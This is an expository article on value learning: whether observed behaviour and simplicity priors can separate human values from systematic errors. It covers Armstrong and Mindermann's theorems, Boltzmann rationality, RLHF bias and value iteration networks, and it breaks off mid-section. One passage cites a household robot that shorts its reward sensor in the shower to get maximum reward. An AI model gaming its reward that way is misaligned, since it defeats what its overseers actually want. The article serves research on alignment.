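# Whether neural networks' inductive biases separate human values from human errors

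## Inferring what people want from flawed behaviour

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer from people's behaviour what they want, so that a machine can help them get it. The main difficulty is that people make mistakes. An observer cannot tell from an act alone whether the person meant to do it or was trying to do something else and failed.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. Almost everyone would conclude that the student misjudged the time, not that the student wanted the late nights. But a log of the student's hours fits both explanations, as well as a third in which the student overestimated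 the work and wanted to finish even later. A program trying to help would suggest an earlier start if it inferred that the student had misjudged the time, but if it inferred that the student enjoyed the late nights, it might, as the paper suggests half in jest, delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

A neural network that learns from records of human behaviour might draw the same conclusions as most people about what those humans want. If it did, the cause could be the way the network learns, information that happened to be in its training data, or assumptions its designers put in. Evidence for one of these explanations is often mistaken for evidence for another.

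### Policies, planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define terms that make the problem precise. A *policy* is a complete description of what a person does in every situation. The student's policy covers this paper, but also what the student would do with six weeks' notice or say if a friend asked how the writing was going. A *reward function* represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each act in each situation. The *planner* is the rule, with all its biases and limits, that turns a reward function into a policy. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then p(R) = π.

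A *split* (a "decomposition" in the papers) is any planner and reward function that together reproduce the policy. One split of the student's behaviour is that the student wants to submit on time but underestimates how long writing takes. Another is that the student wants late nights and plans for them perfectly well. The *intended split* is the one that fits considered human judgments about what the person wants and where they err.

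*Regret* is the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. Suppose the student's true reward function gives 10 points for submitting on time and minus 1 for each late night. The best plan is to start early and have no late nights, which earns 10. A helper that believes the student loves late nights arranges five of them and lets the student miss the deadline. That plan earns minus 5, so the regret is 10 − (−5) = 15.

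Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation cannot identify the intended split between values and errors, even when combined with a general preference for simple explanations. Identifying it also requires a *normative assumption*, a premise about what counts as a value or an error, which observed behaviour cannot supply. One example is "If the student is sorry about the missed deadline, the missed deadline was a mistake", which sounds too obvious to need stating. People fairly often agree about who wanted what and who made a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people already share such assumptions.

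### Noisy rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard technique for inferring what people want from their behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and one that values every act equally makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell used heuristics that favour the reward function that most clearly distinguishes the observed policy from the alternatives.

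People do not behave optimally, so later methods usually make a softer assumption, that people choose better acts more often:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a))

Here P(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and Q(s,a) is the total reward expected from taking a in s and then acting as well as possible. Researchers call this model noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a method built on a version of this idea as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

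Suppose the student can spend an evening writing, with Q = 2, or watching a film, with Q = 1. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the student writes with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, and watches a film with probability 27%. Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards. An observer who sees the student write on 73% of evenings concludes that writing is worth one point more than a film, and attributes the film evenings to noise. This is a good inference if the student's lapses really are random.

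If the student values writing by the same margin but finds films hard to resist, they might write on only two evenings in ten. The backwards calculation then gives ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.4, which wrongly implies that the student prefers films. Watching another hundred such evenings would only make the observer surer of the wrong answer. Many versions of the formula multiply Q by a "rationality parameter" β, which sets how noisy the person's choices are, but a positive β changes only the size of the inferred difference, not its sign.

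The student's mistake is *systematic*, meaning that people make it in the same direction in similar cases. Psychologists call it the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students in the last term of their honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The average forecast was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5, excluding four students who had still not finished two terms later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. Random misjudgment would have produced about as many early finishers as late ones. Students who predicted longer times did take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so the error looks like a consistent shift in forecasts that were otherwise reasonably informed. In a later experiment in the same paper, the optimism disappeared when Buehler and colleagues had people connect their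 past experience to the forecast. That is hard to explain if people who finished late were really getting what they wanted.

Noisy rationality cannot represent this kind of error. The formula allows for randomness in people's choices but assumes that they value each option correctly, whereas the student's values for "start now" and "start next week" are wrong because they depend on a wrong estimate of the work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the general point that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of the value of every act, which people with limited time and attention do not have.

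Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for shaping language models, still relies on this assumption. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for fitting the reward model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is logistic(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. Developers typically hold β fixed, so a choice caused by a well-known fallacy is treated the same way as a slip of the finger. The paper proposes lowering β for each comparison that a second language model judges likely to reflect a cognitive bias. This may well improve the reward model, but it relies on the second model, and whatever shaped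 that model, for a judgement of what counts as a bias, which the comparisons alone could not have supplied.

### Writing the errors into the model

An obvious response is to model people's errors explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for one kind of temptation, *hyperbolic discounting*. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth about $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (about $3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, they switch and take the $100.

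In work by Evans and colleagues, simulated agents walk around a small grid looking for lunch. Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but she passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. A simple love of donuts does not explain Alice's walk, because she would have gone to an identical donut shop nearer the starting point. Her walk makes sense if she wanted the café and failed to foresee the temptation, which the paper calls *naive* planning. Beth is *sophisticated* because she foresees that she would give in.

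The program uses the observed walk to compute the probability of each of many possible agents, which differ in their tastes, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of noise. In the most telling test, an agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour on the café trip. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts, while the program with hyperbolic discounting gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54% chose the café.

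These majorities are slim, and the margin of error on the human figure, seven points either way, includes an even split. The test does establish that a model of people's errors can overturn the rule that people value most whatever they pick most often. People also suggested errors unprompted. When asked to write their own explanations of such walks, they often proposed that the walker did not know a shop was open or had given in to temptation.

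The success depended on the researchers' choice of possible errors and their use of human judgment as the standard for a right answer. They list finding an alternative to that standard as further work. A wrong list of errors can lead an observer to infer the wrong preferences. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer who attributes the student's late paper to hyperbolic discounting, the bias that explains Alice's behaviour, may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing in the short term, when the student actually misjudged time.

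### Perfect prediction is not enough

In a 2015 post, "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued against expecting better data and bigger computers to make such lists unnecessary. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, which is a table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

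Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but he argued that a perfectly accurate model of a person would also reproduce the person's mistakes, such as missed deadlines. To do better than the person by the person's own standards, a machine needs a model of the person's errors to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he wrote. He did not expect such a model to be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is "really" optimising does not help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which hardly anyone wants a machine to pursue on their behalf.

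Christiano conceded that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. One reader replied that a machine unsure of someone's preferences could fall back on protecting that person's ability to choose. This would avoid some of the worst outcomes, though the machine would still need to recognize when it should be unsure.

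The post identifies a gap but does not prove that nothing can fill it. Predicting people's behaviour does not by itself separate their values from their errors, but a system that learns to predict people may still form an internal account of what they want and where they go wrong, depending on how it learns.

### What neural networks add

Many general rules fit any finite set of data. A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one of these rules over others that fit equally well. For example, given the same dots on a graph, one method draws a smooth curve through them and another draws a staircase.

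A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The usual way to set them is *gradient descent*, in which a program repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples, computes which direction to change each number to reduce that error, and moves them all slightly. Many settings would fit the examples equally well, and the starting point and route of the descent influence which one the network ends up with. The training procedure therefore adds its own inductive bias to that of the network's design.

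Most current language models use a design called the *transformer*, which processes text as a sequence of short pieces. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information to each piece from other pieces, in proportions that the network computes from the text. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict human text.

That text includes, for example, the apologies and excuses of people who miss deadlines, and their advice to others to start earlier. A language model therefore learns from people's judgements of their mistakes as well as from the mistakes themselves. Evans and colleagues' program, which learned from walks across a grid, had no such judgements to learn from. If a language model's judgement about the late paper matches most people's, the text may be the reason, and a network with quite different inductive biases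 might have learned the same thing from it.

Saying that a network "sides with most people" can mean three things. One is that it predicts behaviour well, so it would predict from the student's plan that the paper will be late. A stronger claim is that the network can, when asked, separate goals from errors as people do, and answer that the student wanted to be on time but misjudged the work. The claim that matters most for an assistant is that the network relies on this separation when it acts for someone. If it managed the student's calendar, it would reserve five weeks for the next paper because it represents the deadline as the goal and the forecast as the error. An assistant could also reserve the five weeks because its training text contains a lot of advice to allow extra time, without representing what this student wanted or misjudged.

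Christiano's table predicts perfectly but contains no split between values and errors, so the first claim can be true without the other two. Tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, wants and mistakes, provide evidence that a model can also state a person's mental state correctly without using it to predict what they will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. In one test, SimpleToM, the models answered questions about what a character in a short story knows and what the character will do. Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so the model did worse than the 50% expected from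 random guessing because it favoured the wrong answer.

A reminder of the character's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from not using available information, and changing the prompt could fix part of it. The gap also varies with the test. On another benchmark it ranged from zero to about nine points, and on a third, one of the models did better on the applied questions. *SimpleToM* (2024), the paper that introduced the original test, reports in its updated results that larger models, including GPT-5, are affected too, with a drop of at least 30% between the two kinds of question.

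Both papers concern predictions and judgments about characters in stories. An assistant acting on behalf of a real person also has to choose between doing what the person would have done and doing what the person was trying to do.

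## The 2018 result on simplicity and the split between values and errors

Christiano's post left open the possibility that a general principle could pick the right account of a person's errors from all the accounts that fit. The natural candidate is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which scientists use to choose among theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann examined it mathematically in a paper they posted online in December 2017 and presented a year later at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They proved that some badly wrong splits between values and errors are nearly as simple as the simplest possible split. They also argued, without proving it, that the intended split is more complicated than those wrong ones. Their conclusion that Occam's razor cannot find people's values depends on both claims.

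For example, a dieter might buy cake at a bakery window, with the cake in view, but choose salad when ordering a day ahead. Most people would conclude that the dieter wants salad and gives in to temptation at the window.

### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, give the observer the person's whole policy. The observer also knows how the world responds to each act, so it would learn nothing by watching the person for longer. All rewards lie between −1 and 1.

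The paper's Theorem 1 has two halves. First, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. Second, for every planner p that can produce π, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π. The one-line proof of the first half takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The second half only restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce π.

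Suppose someone claims that the dieter hates salad and wants cake at every meal. Paired with a planner that returns "cake at the window, salad when ordering ahead" for any input, this claim fits the dieter's behaviour perfectly, and so does the opposite claim.

This is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in inverse reinforcement learning. If a person always acts optimally, an observer can remove most of that ambiguity by watching the person in enough different environments. If the observer does not know how rational the person is, no number of environments will do. In terms of probability, the observer needs to know how likely the policy is for a given reward function, which means adding up over all possible planners:

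P(π|R) = Σₚ P(π|R,p) P(p)

The term P(p) is the probability that the person plans in manner p. We cannot infer it from behaviour, and we cannot calculate the sum without it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

### The cost of acting on a guess

A helper that cannot tell which reward function is right might try to limit the damage by acting cautiously. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already proved a limit on what caution can achieve, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied an agent that observes its rewards through a channel that may distort them. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot cannot tell from its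 data whether the false reward is the one it observes in the shower or the one it observes for baking cakes.

The proof pairs each candidate reward function with its mirror image. With rewards between −1 and 1, the mirror image of R is −R. Let M be the most total reward that any policy could collect under R, let m be the least, and let V be what the helper's own policy collects. The helper's regret under R is M − V. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the helper collects −V, so its regret is V − m. These two regrets add up to M − m whatever V is, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound:

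max over R of Reg(π,R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′,R)

Every policy therefore risks regret at least half as large as the worst possible regret for any policy. (Everitt and colleagues use rewards from 0 to 1 and pair each reward R with 1 − R, but the algebra is the same.) Since Theorem 1 shows that every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, the bound also applies to a helper that has watched the person for a lifetime.

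Suppose the helper arranges one purchase at the window and one advance order for the dieter, and the only candidates are "salad is worth 1 and cake 0" and "cake is worth 1 and salad 0". Choosing salad both times gives a regret of 0 if the first candidate is right and 2 if the second is. Choosing one salad and one cake gives a regret of 1 either way. No choice guarantees a regret below 1, which is half the worst possible regret of 2.

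*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem about proportions. When the set of candidate reward functions is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under at least one of them. For example, suppose a world has two states, and one candidate rewards being in the first while another rewards being in the second. The safest policy is to alternate between the states, which collects half of the attainable value under each candidate.

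None of this is surprising. Everitt and colleagues note that if every distortion is possible, the observed reward is unrelated to the true one. A NeurIPS referee told Armstrong and Mindermann that their version was essentially the same theorem, with the person's planner as the distorting channel, and advised them to emphasize their findings about simplicity more.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

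Machine learning has many theorems of this kind, and a preference for simplicity usually gets around them. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 expects 10 to come next, although infinitely many rules continue the sequence with 11.

A *simplicity prior* quantifies this preference. Before any evidence arrives, it gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the hypothesis's *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it in a given language. Each extra bit halves the probability. Armstrong and Mindermann chose Kolmogorov complexity as the most general form of Occam's razor they knew.

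All splits of a policy into a planner and a reward function predict the same acts, so observing the person cannot change the relative odds that the simplicity prior gives them. In *Humans have no values*, a blog post with an early version of the argument, the author recalls having expected description length to help. It did not, because all the complexity could be moved into the planner, or all of it into the reward function, while adding little to the description length.

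### Four wrong splits

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate splits*, which reproduce the policy but put all the content in one part.

The indifferent split attributes all of the behavior to the planner. Its planner, p_π, returns the policy π for any reward function, and its reward function is 0 everywhere, so on this reading the dieter has habits but no preferences.

The greedy split puts all the information about the policy in the reward function. In each state s, the greedy planner p_g takes the act a with the highest immediate reward R(s,a). The reward function R_π gives 1 to the act the policy prescribes and 0 to every other act. On this reading, the dieter wants cake at the window and salad when ordering ahead, and never makes a mistake.

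The anti-greedy split negates both the planner and the reward function. The planner, −p_g, picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function, −R_π, gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Under this split, the dieter makes each choice because they hate it.

Double negation also works on the intended split. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses every reward and then plans as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p,R) is the intended split, then −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π, so the *negated split* (−p,−R) produces the same behaviour with the opposite values. The negated split keeps all the psychological detail of the intended split, so it is not degenerate.

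In the dieter's case, suppose the intended reward function gives salad 1 and cake 0 in both situations. The intended planner adds 2 to the score of any cake in view, then picks the option with the higher score. At the window, cake scores 2 and salad 1, so the dieter buys cake. A day ahead, with no cake in view, salad scores 1 and cake 0, so the dieter chooses salad.

| Split | Planner | Rewards at the window | Rewards when ordering ahead | What a helper would provide |
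|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Picks the higher reward after adding 2 to cake in view | Cake 0, salad 1 | Cake 0, salad 1 | Salad both times |
| Indifferent | Returns the policy for any input | Cake 0, salad 0 | Cake 0, salad 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Picks the higher reward | Cake 1, salad 0 | Cake 0, salad 1 | Cake at the window, salad from the order |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the lower reward | Cake −1, salad 0 | Cake 0, salad −1 | Salad at the window, cake from the order |
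| Negated | Reverses the rewards, then plans as in the intended split | Cake 0, salad −1 | Cake 0, salad −1 | Cake both times |

Every combination of cake and salad appears in the last column. If the intended split is right, a helper that acts on the greedy or the anti-greedy split has a regret of 1, and one that acts on the negated split has a regret of 2, the worst possible. The negated split also swaps which act counts as the mistake. Under this split, the dieter wants cake but perversely orders salad, and chooses cake at the window only because temptation outweighs the perversity.

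### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

All four wrong splits are easy to build from any split that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

- f₁ attaches the zero reward function to a planner: f₁(p) = (p,0).
- f₂ attaches the greedy planner to a reward function: f₂(R) = (p_g,R).
- f₃ runs a planner on a reward function to get a policy: f₃(p,R) = p(R).
- f₄ negates both parts of a split: f₄(p,R) = (−p,−R).
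- f₅ turns a policy into the planner that always returns it: f₅(π) = p_π.
- f₆ turns a policy into the reward function for following it: f₆(π) = R_π.

Applying f₃, then f₅, then f₁ gives the indifferent split. The greedy split takes f₃, f₆ and f₂, and adding f₄ at the end gives the anti-greedy split. Applying f₄ alone to the intended split gives the negated split. Each operation is short in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for example, needs a loop over the available acts, a comparison, and a variable to store the best act so far.

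They call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these four constructions adds more than c bits to the description length of a split. By Proposition 7, in a c-reasonable language all three degenerate splits are within c bits of the shortest split that fits the policy. The proof starts from that shortest split. Each construction converts it into a degenerate split and adds at most c bits.

By Proposition 8, the description lengths of (p,R) and (−p,−R) differ by at most c bits. Negating a split twice gives back the original, so if negation adds at most c bits, it also saves at most c bits.

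Both proofs are sound, but their results are modest. The proof of Proposition 7 compares the degenerate splits with the shortest split but doesn't identify the shortest split, which could be the intended one. Theorem 2, stated informally near the start of the analysis, is the stronger claim that the degenerate splits are simpler than the intended one. Propositions 7 and 8 don't establish this.

### Dependence on the description language

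Description length depends on the language the programs are written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their informal theorem is false in some languages. For example, someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the intended split and every other split requires an extremely long program.

The usual reply is that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. A program in one language can run in another with a translator, so the two description lengths differ by at most the translator's length. But the translator can be arbitrarily long, and which languages are reasonable is an old open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it is c-reasonable for a value of c that seems intuitively low enough, but they do not specify that value.

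The condition excludes the contrived language above, because that language makes the degenerate splits far longer than the intended one. It still allows a language that has a short word for the intended split and can also express the six operations briefly. In that language the degenerate splits would be short, as Proposition 7 requires, but the intended split would be even shorter. So the restriction to reasonable languages supports the propositions much better than it supports the claim that the intended split is long.

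### Prior odds for the dieter

For example, suppose the shortest program for the dieter's whole policy takes 1,000 bits and each basic operation takes 20. The intended split takes 1,000 + b bits, where b is the number of bits needed for facts about the dieter's biases that the policy does not already supply. The indifferent and greedy splits each add two operations to the policy, for a total of 1,040 bits, and the anti-greedy split adds three, for 1,060. The negated split adds one operation to the intended split, for 1,020 + b.

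| Wrong split | Length in bits | Odds if b = 0 | Odds if b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1,040 | 2⁴⁰ to 1 for the intended split | 2⁶⁰ to 1 against it |
| Greedy | 1,040 | 2⁴⁰ to 1 for the intended split | 2⁶⁰ to 1 against it |
| Anti-greedy | 1,060 | 2⁶⁰ to 1 for the intended split | 2⁴⁰ to 1 against it |
| Negated | 1,020 + b | 2²⁰ to 1 for the intended split | 2²⁰ to 1 for the intended split |

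If b = 0, the simplicity prior favours the intended split over the indifferent one by 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, to one. Occam's razor would then succeed, even though all the degenerate splits are "close" to the minimum in the sense of Proposition 7. Splits that are close in description length can still differ greatly in probability. No construction uses more than four operations, so this language is 80-reasonable, and a gap of 80 bits would allow odds of more than 10²⁴ to one.

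If b = 100, the prior favours the indifferent and greedy splits equally, each by about 10¹⁸ to one over the intended split. The preference switches at b = 40, the number of bits in five characters of a standard text file. The length of the policy, which might be billions of bits in a realistic case, doesn't affect the odds because it appears in every total and cancels out.

The odds against the negated split depend on an arbitrary choice of language. The table assumes that negation adds length, as it would in a language whose basic planning command maximizes reward. In a language whose basic command minimizes it, the negated split could be shorter by the same margin. Proposition 8 allows either, which is a good reason not to trust a simplicity prior to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

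### The conjecture that the intended split is longer

The case against Occam's razor therefore depends on claim b, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as Conjecture 9: in a reasonable language, the description length of a reasonable split is not close to the minimum among the splits that fit. A "reasonable" split is the intended one. They do not define it formally, and they point out that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem, since a program could then search for a split that satisfied it.

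The argument in the draft that the NeurIPS referees read depended on a formal assumption that information about the person's biases adds more than 5C bits to the description of the policy, where C was a constant for the description length of simple operations. The referee who had recognised the earlier theorem called this assumption strong and unjustified, and thought the factor of 5 looked chosen to make a proof work. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded this referee to raise the paper's score. Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. The published version gives a conjecture and three informal arguments for it.

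One argument is that human biases are extremely detailed. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues on *anchoring*, the influence of irrelevant numbers on people's judgements, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. Labelling this a bias is easy, but the intended split also has to specify its exact size, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in one individual as opposed to a sample. An observer with the intended split can calculate the person's regret in every situation. The degenerate splits don't contain this information, because regret is always zero in the indifferent and greedy splits, and the person loses the same amount at every step in the anti-greedy split.

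Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that abilities people find effortless, such as social skills, are often very hard to program. The comparison is apt, but the argument shows only that the intended split is long. The policy is long too, and it already contains every effect of anchoring on every purchase the person would ever make. Here, b depends on how much of the intended split a short program could not work out from the policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say is the key question.

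They answer that people disagree about what is rational, so any split between values and errors depends on choices that the policy does not settle. They cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour, which she attributed to different cultural ideas of the person. They also cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox.

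The paradox involves two choices. The first is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. The standard theory of rational choice forbids this combination, because the first choice differs from the second only by adding an 89% chance of $1 million to both options. Leonard Savage, who helped found that theory, chose this way in 1952 and later decided he had made an error. Maurice Allais, who had set him the problem, considered the choices reasonable.

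Anyone separating values from errors has to decide whether people value certainty, which would put it in the reward function, or overrate it by mistake, which would put it in the planner. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about what was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any particular split also contains information about whoever made it, including their culture, their personality and even how the question was put to them. For the same reason, an observer cannot simply adopt people's own accounts of their mistakes. Those accounts are part of the policy, but they change with circumstances as trivial as the order of the questions in a survey.

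This is the best of the three arguments, since it concerns information that is missing from the policy. It is weaker when the disagreement is harmless, because a helper does not need one particular split if many would be acceptable. If 1,000 acceptable splits had the same length, their combined probability would be 1,000 times that of any one of them, which offsets about 10 bits of b. People who disagree about the Allais paradox may still agree that the dieter would be better off with the salad. The argument would be stronger with an estimate of how many bits remain once all the acceptable splits count as correct, but nobody has a way to measure that.

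The remaining argument is that people have long looked for a simple rule and failed to find one. Philosophers have proposed methods such as John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two agree, but these methods are vague and disputed. Economists who use the explicit theory of *revealed preference* assume that people want what they choose. This assumption often works as an approximation, but it implies that anyone who fails at something achievable wanted to fail.

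Armstrong and Mindermann call this history indicative but not a proof. It is rather weak evidence about description length, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an object, and short programs can be very hard to discover. A long failed search is therefore compatible with a small b. Critics of the paper have since defended the case b = 0, in which the intended split is itself the shortest way to produce the policy.

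### Measures that count running time

Description length ignores how long a program takes to run, so it might seem to penalise the greedy split too little. To choose between cake and salad, the greedy planner looks up the reward for each. The reward function computes each reward by running the policy to see whether it prescribes that act. The policy therefore runs twice, and it would run 50 times for a menu of 50 items. A measure that counts running time should penalise this.

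In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. For a planner program and a reward program with total length l, which together take t steps to choose an act, the measures are:

Kt = l + log t

KT = l + t

Under each measure, the complexity of a split is the smallest value over all pairs of programs for it. If the dieter's policy takes a million steps to run, the greedy split takes about two million. With base-2 logarithms, the extra million steps add one bit to Kt but a million to KT.

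The indifferent split incurs no penalty because its planner never uses the reward function, so it takes about as long to run as the policy does. For the greedy and anti-greedy splits, Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the reward program's source code instead of only running it to get numbers. The planner first checks whether the code has the form "return 1 if the act matches this policy, and 0 otherwise". If it does, the planner extracts the policy and runs it once. For any other reward program, it behaves like the ordinary greedy planner. The outputs are the same as before, and the extra running time almost disappears.

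Their Proposition 10 states that, under both measures, the indifferent split stays close to the minimum, and so do the other two degenerate splits if planners can read code. They only sketch the proof. The indifferent split does not need the code-reading condition, and it is enough on its own to defeat a simplicity prior if the intended split is long.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some informal remedies. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not help, because the indifferent split has the simplest possible reward function. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not help either, because the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate splits but allow mixtures of them. One mixture would treat the dieter as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends, and nothing suggests that the intended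 split is simpler than that. They conclude that no form of simplicity seems sufficient, though they are extrapolating from two formal measures and a few informal suggestions.

### Evidence from inside the person

The theorems concern behaviour, but people also have an inner life that causes it. Another appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann considers whether this inner life could help separate values from errors. In its example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, which is improbable, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he will. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other for this hand, and her call is consistent with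 both.

Alice's thinking could show whether she is after the money or Bob. If she follows a procedure that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to be after the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to be after Bob. But this works only if the labels accurately describe the parts of the procedure, and a human brain has no such labels.

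*Humans have no values* describes a simpler agent whose values remain unclear even when its mechanism is fully known. The agent's entire program is to press one button repeatedly and to switch to a second button, or back again, whenever an outsider presses a control called X. X could be coercive brain surgery that stops the agent doing what it wants, a release from social obligations that lets it do what it wants, or a change in what it enjoys. Each interpretation implies a different reward function, and nothing in the program favours one over the others.

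Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing between such readings requires a normative assumption. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption for inferring values and simplicity too weak, and hope that a small set of assumptions in between would let a program learn the rest from data. They describe a neural network experiment, then under review, as a promising first attempt. The experiment started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

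## The first neural network trained to learn values and errors together

Shah and colleagues published an experiment of this design in 2019, in the paper that gave the example of the late graduate student. They tested whether a network could learn a person's systematic errors from behaviour, without anyone listing the errors in advance. The network had some success, but only when they also gave it information that behaviour could not supply. In one comparison, they trained the same network on the same behaviour from two different starting points. A helper acting on the inferred rewards collected 86% of the possible reward with one starting point and about 3% with the other.

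### A network shaped like a planning program

The behaviour comes from simulated people, or *demonstrators*, who walk a grid of squares. Some squares are worth reaching, others are worth avoiding, and a step sometimes slips sideways. The network serves as the planner: it receives a map of the walls and a reward for each square, and it outputs the probability of each move from each square.

Its design is the value iteration network, which comes from Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*. Value iteration is a standard algorithm for finding the best route. It gives every square s a value V(s) and updates all the values in rounds:

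Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Vₙ(s′) ]

Here P(s′|s,a) is the chance that move a leads from s to s′, the sum runs over all squares s′, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, every move leads to the intended square, and a single square is worth 10 and ends the walk. After one round, only that square has a value, 10. After the second round its neighbours are worth 9, and after the third the squares two steps away are worth 8.1. The best route always goes to the neighbour with the highest value.

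Tamar and colleagues noticed that each round matches two operations from image recognition networks. The first, *convolution*, replaces each number in a grid with a weighted sum of the numbers around it, using the same weights everywhere. With a separate set of weights for each move, convolution computes how good that move is from every square. The second, *max-pooling*, keeps the score of the best move from each square. Gradient descent sets the weights, so the network can also learn to plan badly. For example, weights that understate the chance of slipping would produce an overconfident walker.

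In tests by Tamar and colleagues, these networks performed better on unfamiliar maps than ordinary image networks did. The design therefore has a strong inductive bias towards planning, which should help when the task is to separate a planner from a reward function.

### Training the planner, the rewards or both

The training error is large when the network gives low probability to the moves that the demonstrator makes. Shah and colleagues reduce this error by gradient descent in three ways:

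- To train the planner, they hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network's weights.
- To train the rewards, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the numbers on the squares until the network reproduces the demonstrator's moves.
- To train jointly, they adjust the weights and the rewards at the same time.

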